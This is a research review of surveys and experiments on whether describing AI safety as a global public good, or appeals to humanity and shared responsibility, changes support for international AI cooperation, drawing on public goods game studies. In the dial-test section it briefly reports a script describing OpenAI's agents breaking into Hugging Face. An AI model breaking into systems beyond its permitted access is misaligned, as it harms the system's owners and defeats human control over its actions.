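Unlike the record of who joined and paid, an experiment can isolate the effect of a phrase, because researchers randomly choose who reads it. Researchers have run several such experiments on AI, mostly with members of the American public, but none appears to have tested the phrase "global public good". The closest evidence is about whether people want international rules for AI at all, and whether appeals to common humanity, fear or shared responsibility change their minds.

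### How people choose between AI policies

If a pollster asks people whether AI should be safe, and then whether it should be innovative, most will say yes to both. In a conjoint experiment, researchers make people choose by showing each person two invented policies, with the features of both set at random, and asking which one the person prefers.

Someone who picks a national safety rule over an international innovation rule in a single comparison may care about safety, or may just distrust foreign governments. But over thousands of random pairs, safety proposals are national as often as innovation proposals are. If respondents still choose the safety proposals more often, the proposals' purpose must be the reason.

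In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method to survey 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs. Three pairs were about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare.

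Safety mattered most to respondents. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They preferred international rules to national ones by only about 3 points, and government rules to rules written by firms by about the same margin.

The gaps look larger when pairs that matched on the feature being compared are excluded. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. When one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation, the figures imply that respondents chose safety about 61% of the time. By the same calculation, they chose international rules over national ones about 53% of the time, a real but mild preference.

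Many respondents did not seem to hold firm views. They chose the first proposal listed 56% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal almost as much as aiming at safety did, and far more than being international. The order was random, so this did not distort the results. About 39% of respondents also failed an attention check, though the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

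The averages hide large differences between countries. The table gives each option's lead in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the alternative, and brackets mark leads too small to distinguish from zero.

| | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | (1.3) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
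| India | (3.0) | (1.6) | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | (−3.0) | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | (0.4) |

People in five countries preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of the two leading AI powers may be protecting their countries' competitive position, as people often do in trade policy. These results are discouraging for a global approach because American and Chinese developers build most of the frontier systems. But Chinese respondents can prefer national rules without opposing cooperation, which China's own government does not oppose either.

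International rules also led by different margins depending on the subject, by 5 points for warfare but only about 2 for policing and the workplace. This is roughly what the theory of public goods would recommend, since a military accident can hurt people in other countries while a biased hiring tool mostly harms people in one. The difference suggests that people consider to some extent whether harm crosses borders, even when nobody uses the term "public good". Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask about loss of control or engineered pandemics, where the case for international rules is even stronger.

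None of the proposals required respondents to accept higher taxes, slower growth or the loss of a national lead in exchange for international rules, so their answers indicate which mechanism they would like but not what they would give up for it.

### The elite comparison

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 people in their sample who had high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs, whom they called elites, with 6,446 who had none of these. The elites' preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and their preference for government rules was 8.6 points stronger. The groups did not differ significantly on international rules.

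If officials and executives resemble this elite group, surveys of the general public will overstate how much decision-makers care about safety. That inference is shaky because Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan the comparison before collecting their data, and the mix of countries may explain part of the result. India and China had the largest shares of high earners in the survey, at 48% and 35%, and their respondents had the weakest preference for safety. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for government rules. Some high earners may therefore have answered as they did because of their country rather than their income. Their opinions also cannot substitute for those of actual officials and executives.

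### Wanting to lead and wanting oversight

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI and also want the most capable systems monitored. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale of importance, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 78% did so for monitoring the most capable systems.

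The RAND researchers then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose someone, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership, ahead of the US government and private firms. Sargent and colleagues conclude that Americans see international and multiparty bodies as trustworthy overseers. The evidence for international bodies alone is weaker, because the public-private option could include a partnership between the US government and American companies.

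In their statistical analysis, the odds that people chose a multinational partnership over "none of the above" rose by about 23% for each extra point of importance they gave to monitoring. People who were more worried about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government or American firms instead. A message that raises concern about unsafe AI might therefore build more support for cooperation than one that raises concern about China. But these are correlations, and people who already like international bodies may be more willing to support monitoring.

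Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 43% of whom thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. RAND's figure was 72%, but the two surveys may have measured much the same attitude, because another 34% of Pew's respondents thought US leadership somewhat important, and many of them would probably have given it a 6 or 7 out of 10. *What does the public think about AI*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that survey results on AI depend heavily on how researchers frame the question, whom they ask and when.

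Two other Pew findings bear on how Americans might receive a public-good framing. More Americans thought China was ahead in AI (36%) than thought the United States was (12%). People who believe their country is behind may hear a call for mutual restraint as a call to accept second place, even though the restraint would also bind the leader. In addition, 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while only 7% expected it to narrow the gap. Americans may well doubt that AI is a global public good, whether or not they think it should be one.

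There is less survey evidence from China. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, report the answers of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates go on to influential careers. About 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 26% agreed. About 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

The students believed that cooperation is necessary, but they were much less willing to slow down. Only 35% would have supported the most demanding form of cooperation, a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43% opposed it. The students also ranked AI as the least likely cause of human extinction on a list that included nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

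The students' answers on cooperation and regulation also matched their government's position. Corvino and Li acknowledge that some students may have given the politically safe answer, particularly since they had to supply their WeChat IDs to be paid. This worry applies less to the question about a pause, because the students disagreed with each other on it.

The students' support for cooperation is compatible with the preference for national rules that Lundgren and Tallberg found in China, because two countries can warn each other about accidents while each writes its own laws. Distrust is a more serious obstacle. In parallel surveys on AI governance, Americans and Chinese both trusted their own government most and the rival government least. If a phrase is more persuasive when it comes from a trusted speaker, Americans may dismiss "international public good" because they have heard it from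 Xi Jinping.

### Appeals to rivalry and to humanity

The closest thing to a test of a public-good message is several years old. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told a sample of Americans that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people read nothing more. Others went on to read one of three short news articles:

- The nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior security official.
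- The arms-race article warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The common-humanity article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

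GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter on this experiment, reports that the articles did little to change people's preferences, except that the arms-race article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. Neither that article nor the appeal to common humanity clearly increased support for cooperation.

This result counts slightly against a public-good framing. Both the Musk and Hawking articles warned of war, so Hawking's appeal to humanity added nothing to the warning and may have weakened it. But the two articles differed in the person quoted as well as the message, and some readers may have found Musk more convincing. Hawking's appeal also differs from the economist's argument for public goods, because he asked people to care about others, whereas the economist's argument can also include the risk that their own country will be less safe if nobody contributes.

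In the same experiment, people's support for building up military AI was almost unrelated to their support for cooperating with China. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always went with opposition to the other. Many saw no conflict between the two policies, and Zhang and Dafoe concluded that messages need to explain the trade-off. Describing AI safety as something that benefits everybody leaves the trade-off out, so people can agree with it without giving up anything they already support.

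### Why small samples settle little

Two more recent American experiments also aimed to raise support for international cooperation on advanced AI, but neither had a significant effect. In one, 39 people considered whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent system, and most concluded they would trust nobody. In the other, 40 people imagined being president and had to decide whether to attack China after an AI breakthrough there.

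Failure to find an effect in samples this small is weak evidence that none exists. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If they compare two groups of *n* people, the smallest effect that meets this standard is about

*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

The effect *d* is in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers spread around the average. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. A result must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a real effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond that for researchers to detect it four times out of five.

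The last column of the table converts *d* into points on a seven-point scale. It assumes a standard deviation of 1.6, which is about what Lundgren and Tallberg found when they asked whether AI needs regulation.

| People in each group | Smallest effect reliably detected | On a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.89 standard deviations | 1.4 points |
| 225 | 0.26 | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.2 points |

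With about 20 people in each group, the two small experiments could reliably detect only effects of nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more. Few short messages change people's minds that much. If the true effect were 0.2, which could still matter across a whole country, an experiment this small would miss it about nine times in ten, while one with 1,000 people in each group would almost never miss it.

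A positive result from such a small sample would also have been hard to trust. An estimated effect would have had to be at least 0.62 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2 standard deviations, any significant increase would have overstated it at least threefold.

The participants also had little room to become more supportive. Their average agreement that no single country should control superintelligent AI was above 6 out of 7, and their preference for a joint international project over a race was about 5.6 to 6.1. Agreement this high is weak evidence of attitudes to AI in particular, since people would probably answer similarly about sole control of almost anything powerful.

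### Shared responsibility and other frames

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes much larger experiments. FrameWorks, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, ran three surveys with a total of 7,867 adults between July 2022 and March 2023. In one, each participant read one of twelve messages or none.

Two of the twelve messages are relevant to the argument about accountability. One told readers that society has "a collective responsibility" to make sure that AI benefits and protects the public. The other was almost the same but assigned the responsibility to the government. Comparing them is a good way to investigate the doubt that Blomquist and colleagues raised, because readers differ only in whom they were told to hold responsible and what they should therefore demand.

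Unlike most pollsters, FrameWorks also asked whether people were confident that "we, as a society," could reduce bias in AI, and separately whether the government or companies would. In a weakest-link problem, a message that raised this confidence could be useful even if it didn't change people's concern for others.

But the FrameWorks experiments cannot settle the matter for AI safety. Their messages were about bias and its effects on Black, Brown and low-income communities in the United States. "Society" meant Americans, who share a government that can tax and regulate them, whereas the world's countries have no such government over them. The 2,931 participants were also split among thirteen groups. Equal groups would have had about 225 people each, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than roughly 0.26 standard deviations. With twelve messages compared against a control, chance alone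 would produce, on average, more than one significant difference for every two outcomes measured. Most of the fieldwork also took place before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, when fewer people had used such a system.

There is some evidence that praising AI can reduce support for regulation. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's effects on the environment. The positive accounts made people more optimistic about AI's environmental impact, more supportive of government subsidies for adopting technology that uses AI, and less supportive of regulation.

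Calling AI itself a global public good also praises it, and could have the same side effect. Calling AI safety a global public good might not, because that phrase reminds people of the danger. An experiment about the environment cannot confirm either guess, but it gives researchers a reason to test the two claims separately. A government that used them interchangeably might increase support for spreading AI while reducing support for controlling it.

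### Which risks move people

Some researchers have looked for the messages most likely to make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI causes human extinction). In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Their choices were used to score each message relative to the others.

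Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is because people avoid thoughts of death and find it hard to relate to a disaster that has never happened. They acknowledge that this explanation comes from other fields and that they have not tested it on AI.

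None of the six themes was about cooperation between countries, but their ranking is still relevant to framing AI safety as a global public good. Protection from catastrophe fits that term best, yet messages about human extinction moved people least. The most effective messages were about harms that a government can largely address by itself. A country can pass a law on chatbots for children, for example, without asking China to do the same. Campaigners who follow this advice may therefore gain support for national rules but not for an international agreement.

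Trippenbach and colleagues hope that independent audits and testing before release could begin as a response to chatbots that harm teenagers, and later help to catch far more dangerous systems. They also warn that politicians might stop at parental controls. Even if the hope is justified, the audits and tests would mostly strengthen regulation within countries, although shared tests could later make it easier to check compliance with an international agreement.

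The scores are also only relative. A message could beat seventeen others and still persuade nobody, which can't be checked without a comparison group that read no message. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one can change the theme's score, and a single unpopular line about AI as a therapist lowered the whole score for mental health. People also named the messages that would make them likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, which is easier than doing either. In focus groups, participants who cared a great deal about jobs often thought retraining was their own responsibility and rarely connected the problem with politics.

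Hearing about a real incident may make catastrophic risk easier to believe in. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second script described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and the danger no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

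This fits the view that events change minds more than descriptions do, but the evidence is weak. Engagious does not give the sizes of its groups or mention a control group. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an argument that AI is dehumanising and an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes, or a different mix of people, could have contributed to the result.

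In the dial tests, some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated its own companies, nothing would restrain China. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They would accept limits on condition that China accepted them too, a condition that treaties and verification can meet. They were not responding to an appeal to humanity. A few focus groups can't show how common this view is, but a large survey could easily measure it.

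### What a direct test would need

An experiment on the phrase "global public good" would not be hard to design. Researchers could describe the same risk and proposed agreement to everyone, then add one sentence that differs by group. Some people would read that AI safety is a global public good, others that AI safety is a matter of national security, and others that AI itself is a global public good. It would also help to vary the speaker, since trust varies so much between countries. Some people could hear the phrase from their own government and others from a rival government.

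The choice of outcome measure would matter more than the wording. Nearly everyone agrees with cooperation in general, so the questions should involve a specific sacrifice, such as accepting foreign inspectors in their country's data centres or paying a tax of a stated amount for safety research abroad. Researchers could also ask how likely people think other countries are to comply, because a framing might work by changing that belief. Detecting an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations would require almost 1,600 people in each group. That is expensive but feasible, since Lundgren and Tallberg recruited about 2,000 in each of seven countries.

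Even a clear result would apply only to the people who took part. A message that persuades Germans may have no effect in India. A single sentence is also usually less persuasive to officials who work on AI every day, because they have already heard most of the arguments.

### Why public attitudes are weak evidence about organisations

None of these studies surveyed officials or company executives about joining a coordination mechanism. Governments and companies decide whether to join, and they often do not do what the public would prefer.

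Public attitudes have not determined AI policy in the United States or China. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the most popular combination was an international safety rule written by governments, which respondents would choose about 59% of the time. The least popular, at about 41%, was a national rule written by technology firms to promote innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg consider the American approach close to the least popular combination and at odds with what Americans prefer. China's government has founded an international AI organisation, although Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

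One reason is that few people rank AI among their main concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when an issue is not prominent, elites and institutions decide most of the policy. A minister can ignore a preference that 60% of voters hold if hardly any of them will base their vote on it.

Decision-makers also face costs that survey respondents do not. Of the terms in the earlier inequality, a survey can roughly measure how much people care about others, but it provides little information about the costs and expectations that also affect a government's choice.

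One of the small American experiments suggests that attitudes and decisions can diverge widely. When participants imagined being president during the AI crisis, 90% of the conservatives ordered a strike on China, compared with 20% of the liberals. A gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance even with ten people in each group. Yet the two groups gave statistically indistinguishable answers about international cooperation, so knowing that people favoured cooperation would not have helped predict who would order a strike. An imaginary crisis is a poor substitute for a real one, but it is closer to a government's position than a question about general principles is.

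Public opinion can still affect whether an agreement lasts. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that unpopular rules are harder to sustain, and an elected government may need voters' tolerance to keep an agreement that becomes burdensome. Organised groups can also turn a widespread but mild preference into political pressure. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a study that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a measurable effect on policy since 1945. Public attitudes are therefore better evidence of whether an agreement could survive than of whether anyone will propose one, though they are weaker evidence of survival in China, where voters cannot remove the government.

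The opinions that matter most to AI companies may be those of their own staff. A company can lose researchers who disapprove of its conduct much faster than it can lose public goodwill. A survey of AI company employees on what they would give up for a coordinated slowdown would be more useful than another national poll.

Testing messages on officials would be harder because there are so few of them. Suppose one official from each of 160 delegations to the UN's Geneva meeting took part in an experiment, and half read that AI safety is a global public good. The researchers could reliably detect only effects of about 0.44 standard deviations or larger. They could learn more by asking each official to make a series of choices between proposals with prices attached, as in a conjoint experiment.

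## Experiments on framing and cooperation outside AI

Economists and psychologists have studied cooperation with real money for about half a century, and in some experiments they changed only how they described the choice. These experiments can measure how wording affects cooperation when it costs people money. The tests of AI messages could not, because people give up nothing when they tell a pollster that they favour cooperation on AI.

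### The public goods game

In the standard game, as Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, ran it, four strangers each receive 20 tokens that they can later exchange for money. Each decides privately how many to keep and how many to put into a group project. The experimenter multiplies the project's total by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. A player who contributes *c* tokens earns

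20 − *c* + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together)

The 0.4 is each player's quarter of 1.6. A contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it up. If each player contributes either everything or nothing, the earnings are:

| Who contributes | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 20 |
| One player | 8 | 28 |
| Three players | 24 | 44 |
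| All four | 32 | – |

This is a small version of the sum problem with ten states. Selfish players keep all their tokens, while a player who valued the others' money half as much as their own would be only just willing to contribute.

In typical experiments, players contribute about half of their tokens in the first round and between 20% and 40% by the tenth. Many players are conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more. Researchers identify them by asking players how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of the group, and then making some of the answers binding. A description of the game that leads conditional cooperators to expect more from others can therefore raise their contributions.

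### Doing good and avoiding harm

In the best-known test of wording, *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle* (1994, published in a journal in 1995), Andreoni described the same game in two ways to 80 American economics students. They played in groups of five, and each player received 60 tokens per round. Each token a player kept earned them one cent, and each token they contributed earned every group member half a cent.

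Half the students read that their contributions would benefit the others. The other half read that every token they kept would cost each of the others half a cent, and that everyone would receive an automatic 120 cents per round. The payoffs are identical. If *g* is what another player contributes and *x* is what that player keeps, then *g* = 60 − *x*. Adding up over the four other players,

½ × (sum of *g*) = 120 − ½ × (sum of *x*)

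Students who read about benefits contributed 33.6% of their tokens over ten rounds, while those who read about harm contributed 16.2%. In the last round, the two groups contributed 20.9% and 1%. Confusion probably does not explain the gap, since only one of the 80 students failed to work out afterwards which choices would have earned the most money. Concern for others' earnings cannot explain it either, because a contribution helped the others equally under both descriptions. Andreoni concluded that people enjoy doing a good deed more than refraining from a bad one.

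In a follow-up by Eun-Soo Park, *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, the negative description mostly affected people who had shown themselves to be individualistic and had little effect on cooperative people.

In a related experiment, Gächter and colleagues gave some groups a project that already held all 80 tokens and let each player withdraw up to 20. Among 704 Americans recruited online, players contributed 52% of the tokens when the project started empty, but left only 39% in it when it started full. The withdrawal version also had more free riders and fewer conditional cooperators. This difference in cooperative attitudes remained after the researchers allowed for players' misunderstandings of the incentives.

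Funding a new AI safety test resembles building up a public good, while holding back a dangerous model resembles leaving one intact. If officials and executives react as these players did, they will be less willing to show restraint than to fund research, even when both cost the same. Advocates might do better to describe restraint as something a company gives the world than as a harm it avoids, though nobody has shown that this would work outside the laboratory.

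### "Community" and "Wall Street"

Other researchers have kept the instructions the same and changed only the game's name, which is closer to what happens when a scientist calls AI safety a global public good. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play seven rounds of a two-person prisoner's dilemma, called the Community Game for some and the Wall Street Game for others. Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher under the Community name. Predictions by people who knew the players did not help identify who would cooperate. A second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors, also found a large effect.

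The American experiment had only 48 participants. If 24 played under each name, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8 to 60 points. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) reports a later experiment with 448 people, which found a difference of 18.5 points between a Community Game and a Stock Market Game.

Ellingsen and colleagues also tested why the name mattered. It might make people want to cooperate, or it might make them expect their partner to cooperate. If the players move in turn, the second already knows what the first did, so expectations should no longer affect the second player's choice, but a desire to cooperate still should. The effect of the name disappeared when players moved in turn, and also when only one of the two controlled their own move. Both results suggest that the name works through expectations.

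Expectations can also reduce cooperation. In *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* (2006, published in a journal in 2011), Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt had 255 students in Bonn play a three-person public goods game. Students who read about "the community experiment" expected less of one another and contributed less than those who read about "the experiment", about 3.5 of their 20 tokens compared with 5.2. The researchers had no firm explanation, but suggested that people with different backgrounds may associate the same word with different things. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports another reversal, with higher contributions under the Wall Street name. The difference vanished once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs.

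Dufwenberg and colleagues also asked students what they thought the others expected of them. Each contributed token returned half its value to the giver, so a student lost half a token by contributing one. Some people feel guilty about letting others down, and a student who minded falling one token short of expectations more than losing half a token would contribute whatever they thought the others expected. The students' answers were consistent with this. If other governments take a declaration seriously, it might therefore influence a government that signs it by creating expectations that its officials do not want to disappoint.

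### Replications and pooled results

The most complete list of such tests is in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023), which covers eleven experiments from 1993 to 2020. Several of them found no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Recent meta-analyses, which combine many studies statistically, have focused on other influences on cooperation. For example, *Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) examined the structure of the games.

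Seven of the eleven experiments compared a cooperative label with another label or none, and reported the size of the difference. A rough average of their results, weighted by number of participants (1,413 in total), is a gain of about 12 percentage points. The average gain is about 16 points in two-person games but only 8 in larger groups. These figures are probably too high because they leave out the negative result from Bonn, for which the list gives no size.

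Most of the comparisons were with an unfriendly label such as "Wall Street". The four experiments that compared a label with an ordinary description found no statistically significant differences. The larger differences may therefore arise partly because unfriendly labels discourage cooperation. If so, officials might encourage cooperation more by no longer describing AI as a race than by starting to describe AI safety as a public good.

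Bernold and colleagues' own experiment complicates this. They gave 188 people in Zurich a game under one of four names: Community, Wall Street, Environment or the neutral "Game". The name made no clear difference to a one-off decision. Over ten rounds, however, people contributed an average of 56% of their tokens under Community, 37% under Wall Street and 42% under the neutral name. Here the friendly label raised contributions more than the unfriendly one lowered them. Most of the gain came from cooperative people, who still gave 67% of their tokens in the final round under Community, compared with 28.5% under Wall Street.

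Contributions under the Environment label, the only one that named a real shared problem, were 48%, not significantly higher than under the neutral name. This label is probably the closest laboratory equivalent to calling AI safety a public good, so the result is weak evidence against the phrase having much effect.

All the results over ten rounds are also less certain than they look, because there were only two sessions for each name. Players in a session kept changing groups and seeing results, so a few generous people could raise everyone's contributions. Andreoni's experiment also had only two sessions for each description, but the difference was already significant in the first round, before players could affect one another.

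*The Potential of Social Identity for Equilibrium Selection* (Roy Chen and Yan Chen, 2011) found that a strong sense of belonging to the same group helped players coordinate in a weakest-link game, where the lowest effort determined everyone's earnings. When Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments in 2016, this was one of the seven they could not reproduce. *Best practices in replication* (Chen, Chen and Riyanto, 2021) traced the failure to a small change in procedure. In the original experiment, the players heard the instructions together and knew that everyone else had heard them, but in the replication they did not. When the researchers restored this shared knowledge, the effect came back.

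This suggests that a framing can help with a weakest-link problem only if each party knows that the others have accepted it. A joint statement by the American and Chinese governments would assure each government of this far better than separate speeches in which each describes AI in its own terms.

Whether groups benefit from letting players pay to fine one another depends heavily on the other features of the game. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) tested this with 7,100 participants and 360 versions of the game, varying 14 features at once. Fines raised contributions from 73% to 80% on average, but players spent and lost so much on them that groups usually ended up poorer. Depending on the version, fines raised a group's performance by as much as 43% or lowered it by as much as 44%.

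Whether players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor of which of these would happen. Ignoring it increased the error of the researchers' predictions by 60%, while ignoring whether the tokens started in private hands or in the shared fund increased it by 18%. The effect of that framing changed direction depending on the other rules. Fines worked better when the tokens started in the shared fund if players could contribute any amount, but worse if they had to give all or nothing.

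Alsobay and colleagues also asked 553 people, including 53 academics, to predict the results of new versions of the game. None did better than the statistical model, and the academics did no better than the general public. These games therefore don't justify much confidence about how a phrase will affect a negotiation.

Communication and enforcement may also influence whether wording affects cooperation. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, labels with moral meanings increased cooperation in one experiment but not in another. The main difference was that, in the experiment where cooperation increased, partners punished players who took advantage of them.

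### Cooperation across countries

Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues (2009), in *Globalization and human cooperation*, came closest to putting a global public good into a laboratory. They recruited people from the general population in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States. Each person divided ten tokens among three accounts:

| Account | What happened to each token | Return to the giver | Total return |
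|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | The player kept it | 1 | 1 |
| Local | The experimenter doubled it and shared it among 4 people from the same area | 0.5 | 2 |
| World | The experimenter tripled it and shared it among 12 people from different countries | 0.25 | 3 |

The world account created the most money in total but returned the least to the person who paid in. People in more globalised countries contributed more to it, as did individuals who had more contact with the rest of the world through work, travel or media. This suggests that contact widens people's sense of whom they should cooperate with. But six countries are too few to separate globalisation from wealth or political history, and people who are already open to foreigners may seek out more contact.

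*Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011), by the same researchers, measured how strongly participants identified with the world as a whole. Those who identified more strongly gave more to the world account, even after allowing for what they expected others to give. This suggests that concern for others can matter separately from expectations, which is encouraging for appeals to common humanity. However, the study did not try to change how strongly people identified with the world, and a feeling acquired over a lifetime may be hard to produce with a phrase.

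People also tend to favour their compatriots. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had more than 18,000 people play a prisoner's dilemma with partners from their own and other countries. Across these nations, people generally cooperated more with their fellow citizens. Appeals to protect the nation can draw on this preference, which appeals to protect everybody have to overcome.

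Societies differ most clearly in how people respond to punishment. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-person game for ten rounds. When players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, average contributions ranged from 18 of 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. In Boston, players mostly punished free riders. In some other cities, players often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, sometimes apparently in revenge. Such punishment was more common where the rule of law and norms of civic cooperation were weak.

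A penalty that one society sees as fair may therefore provoke retaliation in another, which matters for proposals to enforce AI agreements through trade restrictions. But the 16 groups of students do not represent whole countries, let alone their governments.

Without punishment, societies seem to differ little in how much their people cooperate. In *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022) combined 1,506 studies of whether people would cooperate with strangers at a cost to themselves. After adjusting for differences in the studies' methods, they found very little variation between societies, and none of the explanations they tested, such as trust or collectivism, accounted for the rest. These results give no reason to think that the people of one leading AI power are much less capable of cooperating than those of the other.

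### New arguments for climate policy

Tests of climate messages involve a real global public good, although most participants risk no money. In experiments with Americans, reported in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Bernauer and McGrath found that arguments about green jobs and new technology, better health or stronger communities did not increase support for climate policy compared with the usual argument about the dangers of climate change. Campaigners had hoped that this change of emphasis would win people over. One plausible reason it didn't is that people had already heard so much about climate change that a paragraph could hardly change their minds. Most people have heard much less about AI safety, so a new description might have more effect there, at least for a while.

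Larger studies in several countries have found some effects. Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022) ran a conjoint experiment in China, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that positive, global, and health or environment framing increased public support for climate policies. The result for global framing is good news for advocates of a public-good framing, particularly as the experiment included both leading AI powers. But the participants only compared descriptions of policies and did not have to pay for them.

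Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) included a more demanding measure in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Some were appeals to work together or examples of successful collective action. Afterwards the researchers measured four things:

- Belief in climate change rose by 2.3% with the best intervention, which made the problem feel closer to home.
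- Support for climate policy rose by 2.6% when people wrote a letter to someone in a future generation.
- Willingness to share information on social media rose by 12.1% after people read frightening facts.
- Effort on a dull task that paid for planting trees did not rise with any of the eleven, and fell with some of them.

Participants may have put less effort into the tree-planting task because the interventions had already taken up their time. Even so, the results fit the idea that messages mainly affect acts that take little effort. Sharing a post is like using a phrase or signing a declaration, while completing the tree-planting task is closer to making a sacrifice. Measuring only sharing would have made the messages seem much more useful than they were.

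### Experiments with officials and politicians

Few experiments have used people who make policy. *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 102 policy and business leaders who had an average of 21 years' experience of international diplomacy or policymaking. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing.

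In experiments, experienced negotiators rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, and the most experienced demanded the most. Textbook models of diplomacy assume instead that such negotiators will accept any offer that is better than nothing. An appeal to a shared benefit may therefore fail if negotiators think the benefit is divided unfairly. This fits poorer countries' complaint that AI safety rules would make them bear the burden of dangers that others create.

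Experience does not seem to protect politicians from framing effects. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2018) tested how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel make decisions. Their willingness to take risks depended strongly on whether outcomes were described as gains or losses, and on several tasks they were at least as prone to common errors of judgement as ordinary citizens. But they were choosing between policies in a questionnaire, alone and without advisers. The result suggests that framing effects are not limited to students, but it does not show that a cooperative label would change which agreements politicians sign.

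### From players to states and companies

The small sums in most experiments are less of a problem than they seem. On the American television show *Friend or Foe?*, pairs of contestants played a game much like the prisoner's dilemma for between $200 and $16,400. About 55% cooperated when the prize was under $3,000, and almost as many did when it was larger. However, contestants were dividing a windfall. A government that gives up a lead in AI may believe it is risking its country's security, and no experiment can ethically reproduce that.

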